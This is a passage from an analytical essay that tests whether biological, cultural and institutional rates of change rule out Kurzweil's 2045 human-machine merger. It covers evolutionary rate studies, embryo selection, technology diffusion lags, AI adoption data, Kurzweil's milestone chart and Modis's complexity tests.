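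Uyeda, Hansen and colleagues (2011), in *The million-year wait for macroevolutionary bursts*, then used more than 8,000 measurements of body size to study how much animals had changed. They found that over intervals shorter than a million years, evolution was often fast, but the changes stayed within limits and did not accumulate. Over longer intervals, up to 360 million years, the differences grew. The best-fitting model combined small fluctuations with rare, large bursts, which they think occur when a lineage moves permanently into a different way of life. A million years is about 34,000 human generations, so this looks like strong support for the objection from pace.

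Other biologists have disputed both the bursts and their causes. *Want evolutionary change wait a million years* (2011), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True soon after the study, questions the explanation and calls for tests on traits other than body size. Oregon State University, where part of the team worked, says the cause is uncertain and climate change alone does not seem to drive lasting change. Pagel, O'Donovan and Meade (2022), in *General statistical model shows that macroevolutionary patterns and processes are consistent with Darwinian gradualism*, find that random walks biased in one direction can account statistically for large, abrupt shifts in mammals.

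Slow change in the fossil record may also partly reflect which species survived long enough to be measured. In *Extinction and the temporal distribution of macroevolutionary bursts*, De Lisle, Punzalan and colleagues (2020) modelled environments that change faster than populations can adapt. Those populations die out, so the remaining lineages are the ones that never had to change quickly.

#### Biology or a statistical artefact

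Some of the decline in rates comes from plotting rate against time. A rate is an amount of change divided by time, so time appears on both axes. On logarithmic scales, the slope of this graph equals the slope of change against time, minus 1. If the amount of change doesn't depend on the length of the interval, the slope is −1, however the organisms evolved. Gingerich knew this in 1983. A year later Stephen Jay Gould called the pattern a "psychological and mathematical artifact", partly because palaeontologists tend not to compare fossils that differ too much.

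De Lisle and Svensson (2025), in *Revisiting evolutionary rate–time relationships*, reanalysed six well-known datasets and found that variation in interval length alone explained over 99 per cent of the pattern. Their simulations produced falling rates from processes that ran at a constant rate. They recommend plotting the amount of change, rather than the rate, against time, which avoids putting time on both axes.

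O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales*, attribute the higher rates measured over short intervals to measurement error. Suppose a biologist misjudges the average body size in an animal population by 0.2 standard deviations. If the two samples are one generation apart, the mistake looks like evolution at 0.2 haldanes, and if they are a thousand generations apart, it looks like 0.0002. They randomly shuffled the amounts of change in published datasets among the intervals to see how much of the pattern could arise without any link between change and time. A curve fitted to the shuffled body sizes from Uyeda's study explained 85.6 per cent of the variation in the real rates, compared with 86.9 per cent for a curve fitted to the real data.

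The shuffling test is good evidence that the graph of falling rates contains little information, but weaker evidence that measurement errors caused the pattern. Real fluctuations that stay within limits, which Uyeda and colleagues describe for intervals under a million years, would also make the amount of change nearly independent of time, so the pattern would survive the shuffling. O'Meara and Beaulieu found wide scatter among rates measured over the same interval, but some of it must come from species that really evolved at different speeds.

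Harmon and colleagues treat the pattern as an artefact in a broader sense, caused partly by errors and partly by models that describe evolution badly, though they consider the causes still unsettled. Reijenga and Close (2025) studied how often groups of organisms arise and die out. In *Apparent timescaling of fossil diversification rates is caused by sampling bias*, they found that the pattern in these rates disappears from the fossil record once they correct for uneven sampling. This may not hold for changes in body size, because counting groups and measuring bodies involve different errors.

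A critic of Kurzweil doesn't need biologists to settle whether this pattern is biological or an artefact, because in either case an average over two million years is the wrong standard for a forecast about two generations. If the pattern is biological, evolution has different net speeds over different intervals, and if it is an artefact, noise inflates the short-term figures. The brain has grown by a tiny average amount per generation since *Homo* appeared, but it may have grown much faster at some times and hardly at all at others. The breeder's equation is a better basis for the genetic objection because it gives a limit for the interval in question without assuming a usual pace.

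The same findings also remove a possible argument for Kurzweil. Recent comparisons tend to cover short intervals, so evolution appears to speed up towards the present, much as his law of accelerating returns would predict. Harmon and colleagues doubt that constant acceleration explains this, because short intervals in the distant past show high rates too. Kurzweil's chart of milestones is separate evidence, but he cannot use this apparent rise to support it.

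### Does it matter that the merger is not genetic?

The genetic objection to the merger fails because, as Kurzweil replies, the merger needs no new genes, and the breeder's equation limits only traits that change through inheritance. But biological evolution is too slow to improve the brain in time, so the brain that joins the machine would learn no faster than today's and be just as easily injured.

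*Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* describes human biological and cultural evolution over the past million years as closely linked and accelerating, and it compares its own stages with Kurzweil's epochs. But it calls his calculations of the Singularity's date obsolete, because scientists are still far from understanding the human brain. This objection concerns his expectations about neuroscience, and one can accept it without believing that evolution limits the pace.

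#### Engineered genes still need time to grow up

Genetic engineering could in principle avoid the limits described by the breeder's equation. Under selection, useful alleles take generations to spread through a population, whereas an engineer could put many of them into one embryo. The changes would be heritable if they also reached the embryo's future eggs or sperm.

But a child still has to grow up. A child conceived in October 2026 would be born in mid-2027 and turn 18 in 2045. Researchers would have to wait about that long to learn whether a set of edits had improved adult thinking, so there is time for at most one round of trial and error before the end of 2045. Everyone who will be 19 or over at that point is already alive, so changes to embryos cannot affect them.

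Choosing among embryos would not achieve much more in that time. Suppose parents could pick the best of ten embryos with a perfect genetic test for a trait whose heritability is 0.5. Embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do, with an inherited standard deviation of about half the trait's standard deviation in the population. The best of ten would on average be 1.54 times this amount above the family mean, a gain of about 0.77 population standard deviations. This is slightly less than the gain from one generation of the extreme breeding programme, but it would not require most people to remain childless.

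A laboratory that could make eggs and sperm from the cells of embryos might complete several generations of selection in a few years. This would be the fastest genetic route, because no generation would have to grow up before the next was produced. The children from the last round would still have to grow up, and those from embryos selected in the 2030s would be at most about fifteen in 2045. Editing genes in the brain cells of living adults avoids this wait, but such a change is not heritable and should be classed as a medical treatment.

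### Could humans and AI become one evolutionary individual?

Some biologists discuss a merger of humans and AI as an evolutionary event. They use "merger" in a different sense from Kurzweil's, and their version, unlike his, depends on change over generations.

Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing dependence between people and AI could create a new evolutionary individual, meaning something that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits as a whole, so that natural selection can act on the whole. They call the question speculative. Their main precedent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, is the ancient fusion of two microbes that led to complex cells. The microbes, which had once reproduced separately, began to reproduce together, and one of them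 became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy.

Paul Rainey had stated the central condition two years earlier in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), arguing that children must inherit the interactions between people and AI that affect survival and reproduction. They could inherit these without DNA if each child received a device with algorithms copied from its parents' devices. Children would then resemble their parents in their AI as well as in their genes, and selection could favour some combinations over others.

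Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, works out three ways in which humans and AI might become linked.

- AI systems could persist and guide human life without reproducing. They would change which people do well, as large institutions already do, but there would be no offspring of the human-AI pair and so no new individual in the full sense.
- AI systems could reproduce and evolve by themselves, and then form lasting partnerships with people, as separate species do in symbiosis. Conflicts of interest between the partners would have to stay under control.
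- Parents could pass AI systems on to their children under a stable rule, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate. The pair would then have parents and offspring of its own.

These conditions are different from what Kurzweil forecasts, and either his merger or Rainey's could happen without the other. If each child had to start again with new nanobots, a person whose brain was full of them would not be part of a new evolutionary individual, just as a vaccinated person is not. A family that handed down an AI assistant could meet Rainey's condition without any device in the brain.

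The pace also differs, because selection on pairs of humans and AI works through repeated rounds of births and differences in success, so it would take many generations of people to shape the pair. An inheritance rule could be in place by 2045, but by then parents could have handed AI systems to only one generation of children, few of whom would have children themselves, so evolution under the rule would hardly have started. The objection from pace therefore succeeds against this kind of merger.

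Rainey describes one evolutionary process whose speed might not depend on the length of a human generation. A business could store its routines, knowledge and training methods in an AI system, copy the system into a new setting and recruit new people there. The new business would resemble the old one and could be copied in turn. Market competition would favour the combinations of people and AI that spread best, and employees would keep their jobs as long as they fitted in with the system. Companies can open branches within months, so this selection could run much faster than selection among families. However, it would change organisations without giving any employee a more powerful brain.

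Whether such organisations would count as individuals is disputed. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human social evolution may include major transitions without creating new evolutionary individuals. The paper covers human groups in general, but it is also unclear whether a business that copies its AI really reproduces as a unit. Rainey does not promise that people would benefit if it did. In every known transition, the parts of a new individual have lost independence, and he warns that humans could end up like the mitochondrion, essential to the whole but no longer in control of it.

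## How fast culture and institutions change

Kurzweil's merger needs no new genes, but people would have to want machines in their brains, and governments would have to permit them. If habits and institutions, like genes, take many generations to change, the objection from pace still applies.

### Pots, arrowheads and pop songs

*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault 2012) was the first systematic comparison of the speeds of cultural and biological evolution. It compared 573 rates of change in human artefacts with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals. The artefacts came mostly from North American archaeology and included arrowheads, cooking pots, clay pipes and longhouses. Each rate describes the change in a single dimension, such as the thickness of a pot's wall, measured in darwins. One darwin is a change by a factor of e in a million years.

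Cultural rates, like biological ones, are lower when measured over longer intervals. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the two lines at equal intervals. The middle row of the table applies his lines to the nineteen years from 2026 to 2045.

| Interval | Typical change in an artefact | Typical change in an animal | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
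| 19 years | 7% | 3% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% | 5.7 |

Culture changes faster than biological evolution, but not by a large factor over a human generation. Comparing the two by calendar time understates the difference, because many animals breed far sooner than people do. Perreault also calculated change per generation, using 20 years for a human generation and excluding the fossils, and found that culture changed faster over every interval.

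Artefacts, like species, seem to change faster the closer they are to the present. Perreault found that this pattern in artefacts is also at least partly an effect of measurement, because archaeologists tend to measure recent objects over shorter intervals. The apparent acceleration is therefore weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns.

Perreault's typical rates aren't an upper limit, though. Kurzweil's 11,200-fold growth in computing per dollar between 2005 and 2024 is roughly 490,000 darwins, or 130 times the typical rate for an artefact over the same interval. Perreault is unsure whether his findings extend to information technology, or to social norms and political institutions. He also thinks his sample may miss the fastest changes, because archaeologists often can't tell whether a people changed its tools quickly or a new people moved in.

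Ben Lambert of Imperial College London and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in 2020. They compared pop music, novels, clinical papers and cars with wild populations of Darwin's finches, a snail and two kinds of moth. They found that culture was changing no faster than the animals, according to Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*. According to Scientific American, biologists had originally chosen to watch these animals in the hope of seeing evolution happen, so their rates of change are probably near the upper limit for evolution.

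The two results are compatible. Perreault's animals include many slow ones, whereas Lambert's team used some of the fastest. Perreault objected in Inside Science that the team's animals have generations of about a year. A moth that breeds every year goes through 25 to 30 generations in one human generation. If culture changes as fast as the moth, it changes as much in one human generation as a species with our generation length would in 600 to 900 years. Even on Lambert's figures, then, culture changes much faster than human genes.

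Neither team measured computers, the most relevant technology. Armand Leroi, a member of Lambert's team, told Inside Science that they would almost certainly turn out to evolve very fast compared with animals.

Lambert's team found that much of modern culture hardly changes over the long run, and they attributed this to "some constraining force". Perreault gives an older example, the Japanese sword, which smiths have made by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. But an average over a long period can hide short bursts of change. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes a prehistoric record in which long periods of little change alternate with sudden shifts such as the spread of farming. No one could have predicted farming from the average rate of change in stone tools over the ten thousand years before it.

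A better cultural argument for the objection is that the merger needs knowledge that takes many generations to accumulate. *The cultural evolution of technology* points out that even the tools of simple foraging societies are usually beyond what one person could invent, and populations build them up over many generations. A device that joins a brain to a computer needs more accumulated knowledge than those tools do. But engineers in 2026 already have most of what earlier generations learned, so the argument depends on how much is still missing, and rates of change in pots and songs don't measure that.

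Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine argued in 2025 that culture now outpaces genes in human adaptation. Their argument weakens the genetic objection to Kurzweil, since it implies that people already adapt mainly by other means. But it does little to support his date, because cultural change could be faster than genetic change and still take centuries. If culture sets the pace, critics should examine how fast culture changes.

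### Do people change their minds?

People get their genes only from their parents, but they also learn from teachers, peers and strangers. A habit can therefore spread through a living population much as an epidemic does. It can also spread by cohort replacement, when older people die and younger people who have the habit take their place. Cohort replacement can't go faster than people age and die.

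Public opinion can change greatly within about one generation. In 1972 more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running poll, dropped the question. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, studied how such changes happen. They used 183 of the survey's questions on attitudes and habits, which the same people had answered three times between 2006 and 2014.

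Their test compares how well people's first and second answers predict their third. If people change their minds for good, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does. If they only waver around a fixed opinion, both should predict it equally well.

One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all of them had been wavering, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer the third time. In fact, 147 did. The difference suggests that only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, had made a lasting change.

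Most of the other questions gave similar results. There was no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, and no more than 5 per cent of people showed it on any question. Where age made a difference, lasting change was usually more common among people aged 30 or younger. Changes also tended to last when something external supported them, such as friends made at church or a gun the person had bought. By that logic, a person who got a brain implant would probably keep it, though nobody has tested this.

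Kiley and Vaisey take their results as broad support for cohort replacement, but their method can't divide the total change in public opinion into a personal part and a generational part. If every adult moved the same distance in the same direction, the model would treat the move as background and count no lasting change. Each group of people also took part for only about four years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer panels and allows for lasting change in adulthood, in line with growing evidence that people change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* traces the disagreement to researchers asking whether adults change rather than how much.

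#### How many of today's adults will be gone by 2045

Round figures for the United States show roughly how much cohort replacement could do by 2045. The country has about 267 million adults. About 3.1 million people die each year, and the number will rise as the population ages. If deaths average 3.4 million a year, about 65 million people will die in the nineteen years to 2045. Nearly all of them are adults today, and they make up about a quarter of today's adults. Over the same period, about 77 million people who are now children or not yet born will turn 18. Without migration, they would make up a little over a quarter of adults in 2045.

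The world as a whole is younger. About a fifth of its 5.9 billion adults will die by 2045, and about a third of the adults alive then are not yet adults today.

If every American who dies by 2045 would have refused a brain implant, every new adult wanted one and nobody else changed their mind, support would rise by at most 28 percentage points. If new adults were only 30 points more likely to want one than the people they replaced, support would rise by about 8 points. Generational replacement alone therefore can't turn the merger from a fringe idea into a general practice by 2045. Kurzweil also expects medicine to greatly lengthen life, which would slow replacement by keeping more of today's adults alive.

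But new technology can spread among existing adults without a younger generation replacing them. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 per cent of respondents to its American survey said in May 2026 that they used generative AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which made such tools popular, three and a half years earlier. At the rate above, about 5 per cent of adults had come of age in that time, so nearly all the growth must have come from people who were already adults. The settled opinions that Kiley and Vaisey studied, on matters like abortion and race, may be a poor guide to how adults respond to products that didn't exist when their opinions settled.

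#### When a leading scientist dies

Institutions can also hold back new ideas until their senior members leave or die. The physicist Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth is accepted because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. The study compared 3,076 small research fields that had lost one of these scientists with about 31,000 similar fields whose leading figures had lived on.

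After a star scientist died, the number of papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison fields. Papers by outsiders, who had never worked with the scientist, rose by 8.6 per cent. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem not to have wanted to challenge a dominant figure, and in some fields the star's close colleagues went on discouraging them after the death.

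Planck was partly right, but the effect is modest. If the stars had lived, outsiders would still have published about 92 per cent as many papers. These fields also work within an accepted framework, whereas Planck was writing about scientific revolutions, and earlier tests gave little support to the idea that older scientists accept revolutions more slowly. The result is relevant to brain implants because research on them belongs partly to the life sciences. It suggests that established scientists slow a field down but do not stop it for a generation.

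### From invention to use

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention. That is more than one and a half generations, and more than twice the time left until 2045. The average includes poor countries as well as rich ones, and it measures only how long a technology takes to first arrive in a country. Most people there may wait much longer.

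Newer technologies arrived sooner. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) note that this acceleration ran through the whole two centuries and so began long before computers. This fits Kurzweil's view that technological change speeds up.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2026 report, extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years. The table gives some of the results.

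| Technology | Year from which they count | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Liver transplants | 1963 | 19 |
| Heart surgery | 1968 | 13 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

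Across all the technologies, the lag shrinks by about 1.1 per cent with each later year of invention, so it halves every 62 years. This is acceleration, but it is slow by Kurzweil's standards. For technologies invented after 1990, the lag shrinks by 5.7 per cent a year and would halve every twelve years, but that estimate comes from just three technologies, all generations of mobile network.

Those short recent lags also partly reflect how Fink and colleagues measure them. They start from a laboratory silicon cell for solar power and a prototype for electric cars, but from the commercial launch in Norway for 4G, so the 4G lag leaves out years of development that the other two include. Their data end in 2023, so any country with a 4G lag of more than fourteen years is not yet in the figures. A new mobile network can also use many of the old one's masts and customers, whereas the merger has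 nothing comparable to build on.

Transplants and heart surgery are closer precedents because they also require hospitals, specialists and patients willing to have an operation. Their lags of 13 to 19 years are short by historical standards, but each figure is based on only 16 to 24 countries.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and the uptake of AI

Some researchers expect AI to spread at the pace of earlier technologies. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, developed this view with Sayash Kapoor in a 2025 essay. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their project, Narayanan writes that AI will transform society "over decades". He and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from making useful products, and both from the spread of AI through society. Laboratories can invent quickly, but people and organisations then have to learn to use the products and rearrange their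 work around them. A sudden improvement in AI therefore need not change society equally quickly.

Uptake figures from 2025 and 2026 support both sides. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, less than four years after its release, so it spread far faster than new technologies usually do. But the share of American firms using AI rose only from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031. Adoption may well speed up before then, since the middle of an S-curve is its steepest part.

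The gap is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since people can try a chatbot in a minute, whereas a firm may have to change its procedures and retrain its staff. But the figures don't measure the same thing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that individuals' answers may leave out AI built into other software. It thinks firms' use of AI in production could be a better sign of the technology's economic value, although obstacles to adoption affect that measure too. A yes-or-no count of firms also gives a large company that has rebuilt its business around AI the same weight as a small one that uses it to write letters.

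*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to inferring from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with earlier technologies, and from that continuity that it is normal. The objection is fair, because a technology can start slowly whether its later effects are ordinary or extraordinary, and we can't tell which to expect from the first few years of adoption figures. Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves wary of reading too much into single events. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they find it strange that interest in their essay surged when GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, disappointed people. We should be just as cautious about eight months of survey data on firms.

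The popularity of chatbots is weaker evidence for Kurzweil's forecast than it seems. It does support him by showing that hundreds of millions of people will quickly hand part of their thinking to a machine. But they use AI as a separate tool they can close at any time, and someone who likes a chatbot may still refuse to let a machine into their bloodstream.

### What the cultural record allows by 2045

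Opinion on interracial marriage shifted in about one generation, and generative AI reached most Americans in a few years, so cultural change does not always take many generations. A critic who wants to rule out the merger on cultural grounds needs a narrower claim about medical technologies that people have to accept into their own bodies.

Suppose that engineers build the first working brain nanobots in 2035, in the middle of the decade in which Kurzweil expects them. If the nanobots spread with the same average lags as transplants and heart surgery, a typical country in those samples would start to use them between 2048 and 2054. The quickest tenth of countries took at most 6 years for kidney transplants, 9 for heart surgery and 14 for liver transplants, so at the pace of kidney transplants a few countries might start by 2041. Some people could then have merged with machines by 2045. That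 would satisfy Kurzweil's forecast if, as he says, not everyone has to take part, but not a forecast about humanity in general.

None of this shows whether anyone can build such a device. But if it spread at the pace of transplants and heart surgery, it would have to exist by some point between 2026 and 2032 for a typical country to start using it by 2045.

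## Long historical series: milestones, population and output

Kurzweil's answer to the objection from pace requires history as a whole to have been speeding up. Arrowheads, opinions and hospital equipment change at different speeds, and none of them shows whether this has happened. Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of great events going back to the origin of life. Other researchers have looked for the same acceleration in world population and economic output, which avoids having to decide which events were great.

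### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

Each point on the chart marks a milestone, such as the first multicellular life, the invention of writing or the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows the time from it to the next one on the list. Both scales are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, with gaps between milestones of hundreds of millions of years at one end and a few decades at the other.

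The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the biological events arbitrarily. Mammals, primates and early humans are on the chart because they lead to us. A similar list for the ancestry of cows would match ours for the first few billion years. The blog post *ray kurzweil’s exponential mythology* (2009) adds that the chart leaves out dead ends and mass extinctions.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier raised the same suspicion before the book came out. In *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2001) lists the American Revolution, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement, gay rights and animal rights. He writes that anyone plotting these would have seen moral progress heading for a singularity around 1969.

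Kurzweil answered the charge of arbitrary choice with a second version of the chart, which combines 15 lists compiled by other people and shows roughly the same line. Much of this material came from Modis, who had averaged 13 sources into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. The second chart rules out the idea that Kurzweil rigged the list himself, but it doesn't resolve Myers's objection. All the compilers were interested in how the world led to people, and averaging their lists removes individual quirks but leaves any bias they share.

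#### How much of the line comes from the axes

Critics also say that almost any list of events will form a straight line on a chart of this kind. As with evolutionary rates, time appears on both axes. The gap after an event can't be longer than the event's age, because the next event on the list has already happened. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) reprints 28 milestones, and the gap after each is between 35 and 90 per cent of its age. Differences of that size hardly show on a chart that spans more than eight powers of ten.

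The shape of the plot depends on the choice of events as well as the axes. Great events exactly a billion years apart would form a horizontal line. But nobody would draw up such a list, because 27 equal steps from the Big Bang to the internet would each last about 570 million years, and the whole of human history would fit into the last one. A short list that includes both the first mammals and the telephone must have shrinking gaps. On Modis's list, each milestone is on average 2.2 times as close to the year 2000 as the one before it, and the first and last dates alone determine that average.

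In an email that appears in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil writes that the point of this chart is simply to show that change has accelerated in the past. The chart can't show even that by itself if the choice of list guarantees that the gaps between milestones shrink.

#### Better memory for recent events

In the essay *2006* (2007), the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber arranges his own list of history's great turning points so that each comes about half as long before a final date, around 2040, as the previous one. He allows an error of roughly 10 per cent in each date. But he doubts the pattern in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, where he suggests that people and history books may give equal space to periods that double in length as they recede into the past. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as events from four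 to eight lifetimes ago.

A simple example shows how this would affect the chart. Suppose that one great event has happened every ten years throughout human history, so the pace has never increased. Suppose also that historians remember only one event from each period, and that each period is twice as long as the one after it.

| Period, in years ago | Great events that happened | Event that makes the list | Gap to the next event listed |
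|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1 | 10 years ago | none yet |
| 10–20 | 1 | 20 years ago | 10 years |
| 20–40 | 2 | 40 years ago | 20 years |
| 40–80 | 4 | 80 years ago | 40 years |
| 80–160 | 8 | 160 years ago | 80 years |
| 5,120–10,240 | 512 | 10,240 years ago | 5,120 years |

The gap between each listed event and the next is always half the age of the earlier event, so the events fall exactly on a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The gaps shrink from 5,120 years to ten, even though great events occurred at a constant rate.

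Kurzweil's fifteen lists don't answer this objection, because their compilers all lived at about the same time and would have forgotten the same things. Modis, who raised the same doubt in 2012 over what he calls his editor's vehement objections, offers a better reply in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis 2025). He argues that the most important events probably survive in memory, and that his fitted curve depends mostly on milestones since the Renaissance, which is too recent for any to have been forgotten. This is plausible for printing and the steam engine, but it defends only the last five or six centuries of a chart that looks like a law of nature because it covers billions of years.

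#### A line that ends in the present

In his Washington Monthly piece, Kevin Drum accepted most of Kurzweil's forecast but noticed that the line on the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. When he extended the line to the month before he wrote, it implied that great inventions should have been arriving about a week apart.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium), Kevin Kelly explains that Kurzweil's milestone chart measures time back from the present, so the gaps between milestones shrink to nothing at whatever date the chart is drawn. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

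Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show the future, and that a forecaster may extend a straight line only if the time axis is linear. He pointed to another of his charts, which has a linear time axis and shows how long communication technologies took to reach mass use.

Kurzweil is right about the future, but Drum extended the line only from about 1975 to 2005. Anyone could count the inventions of those years, and they were not arriving weekly. Kurzweil's rule against extending the line would also prevent him from using it to support 2045 or any other date.

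### Letting the data choose the date

We can repair the chart by measuring each event's distance from a fixed future date and estimating that date from the data. The gaps between events then shrink towards that date instead of towards the date the chart is drawn. The curve becomes a hyperbola, and the formula gives infinitely many events in the estimated year.

Andrey Korotayev, a Russian anthropologist and historian, made such fits in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. He used Kurzweil's series and a similar one by the physicist Alexander Panov, which runs from the origin of life to the information revolution. The fits are very close, and the fitted curves reach infinity in the late 2020s. Korotayev finds more reason to see that point as an inflection, after which global change will slow down, than to expect an explosion.

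The close fit is weak evidence for the date at which the curve reaches infinity, because old events barely constrain that date. Modis puts the invention of writing 4,907 years before 2000. Moving the date of infinity from 2027 to 2100 changes the interval between it and the invention of writing by 1.5 per cent, far less than the uncertainty about when writing began. Only the last few milestones are recent enough to help distinguish between the two dates. If the curve reaches infinity in 2027 and the gaps between milestones keep shrinking as they did on Modis's list up to 1950, further milestones should have come in about 2012, 2020 and 2024.

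### Modis's test

Modis turned this kind of prediction into a test. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed all the milestones were equally important, which makes the complexity each one adds inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. This "complexity" is therefore calculated only from the gaps between dates.

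Modis fitted two curves to the data. On one, complexity grows by a constant factor with every milestone. The other is bell-shaped, because he expects complexity to peak and decline. He compares this to a cup of coffee with cream, which is simple to describe before stirring and after thorough mixing, but complicated in between. The two curves fitted about equally well except at the last point, where the growing curve was too high. The data therefore gave little reason to choose between them, but they led to very different predictions for the milestones after the internet, which he dates to 1995.

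The last row of the table is calculated from Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Milestones are assumed to arrive in proportion to that rate, which is scaled so that exactly one arrived between 1950 and 1995.

| Milestones after the internet | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's growing curve | 2009 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 |
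| Modis's bell-shaped curve | 2033 | 2078 | 2146 | 2270 | 2515 |
| Rate doubling every decade | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 |

Modis counted no new milestones. He wrote that there had been many smaller advances, but nothing like the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. His earlier count, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, had already found none of the three milestones expected by 2018 under the growing curve.

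Kurzweil could object that Modis tested a curve that reaches infinity, since Kurzweil rejects infinite growth. Modis calls the growing curve exponential, but it is exponential only if time is counted in milestones. In calendar years, the gaps between milestones shrink by a factor of 2.1 each time and add up to about 27 years, so the curve reaches infinity around 2022. The objection doesn't help Kurzweil much, because his milder rule implies about as many milestones by 2021 and about eight by late 2026.

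#### Does AI change the tally?

Modis has since revised his count, and his 2025 paper treats the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet, the transistor and the printing press. That is ten years earlier than his bell-shaped curve predicted. The growing curve was further off, since it implied five milestones by 2021 and Modis now counts one, in 2023.

For the new count he used only human history and combined 128 events into 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. He wrote to more than 100 Nobel laureates for suggestions. The lists he used include Carl Sagan's *Cosmic Calendar*, one by the biochemist Paul Boyer, one he had made with a colleague, and one from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. His new bell-shaped curve puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. The old curve had dated the second milestone after the internet to 2078, so a single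 new event made that date more than 25 years earlier.

Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, argues that complexity may now be at its peak. He finds that the gaps between milestones have recently been shrinking more slowly, but they have not started to grow. On his main list, the gap is 55 years from modern physics to the cluster around nuclear energy and DNA, 44 years from that cluster to the internet, and 28 years from the internet to AI, which is the shortest gap of all. The decline appears only in the part of the curve that extends beyond the data.

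A supporter of Kurzweil could count the milestones of the same thirty years differently. Modis's newest milestone combines AI, big data and social media. Counting these separately and adding the smartphone and gene editing gives the five milestones that the growing curve required. Modis could fairly reply that he grouped older events just as broadly, since one milestone covers electricity, radio, the telephone, television, the car and the aeroplane. But how to group events is a matter of convention, which no measurement could settle.

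It is also unclear who should judge the milestones, or when. Modis says that people recognised most of them instantly, but in 1948 The New York Times gave the transistor only a few paragraphs in its radio column. Modis also recalls a woman who told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, and he wonders whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. A fair test would need judges who fixed the rules for grouping and dating milestones in advance and then waited a few decades. Until someone runs such a test, the milestone record is too unreliable to refute Kurzweil. It also can't confirm his forecast, which matters because he offered it as evidence.

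#### Innovation per person

Jonathan Huebner, an American physicist, compared the number of innovations with the number of people who could produce them, and argued in 2005 that the rate of innovation had long been falling. One such measure, patents per thousand technical workers, peaked between 1850 and 1900.

The per-person decline that Huebner reports is compatible with Kurzweil's acceleration, which requires only that total output rise. If a country has ten times as many engineers and each obtains half as many patents, the total is still five times as high. But the decline matters because, if each new idea takes more work than the last, progress speeds up only as long as the number of researchers, human or artificial, grows fast enough to compensate.

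### The population that was to become infinite in 2026

World population needs no judges, and for a long time it seemed to fit a hyperbola extremely well. In *Science* in November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a formula based on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

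N is the number of people and t is the year. When t reaches 2026.87, the formula divides by zero and N is infinite. That date is Friday, 13 November 2026, which the three called doomsday, with an uncertainty of 5.5 years. The population estimates differed from the curve by about 7 per cent on average.

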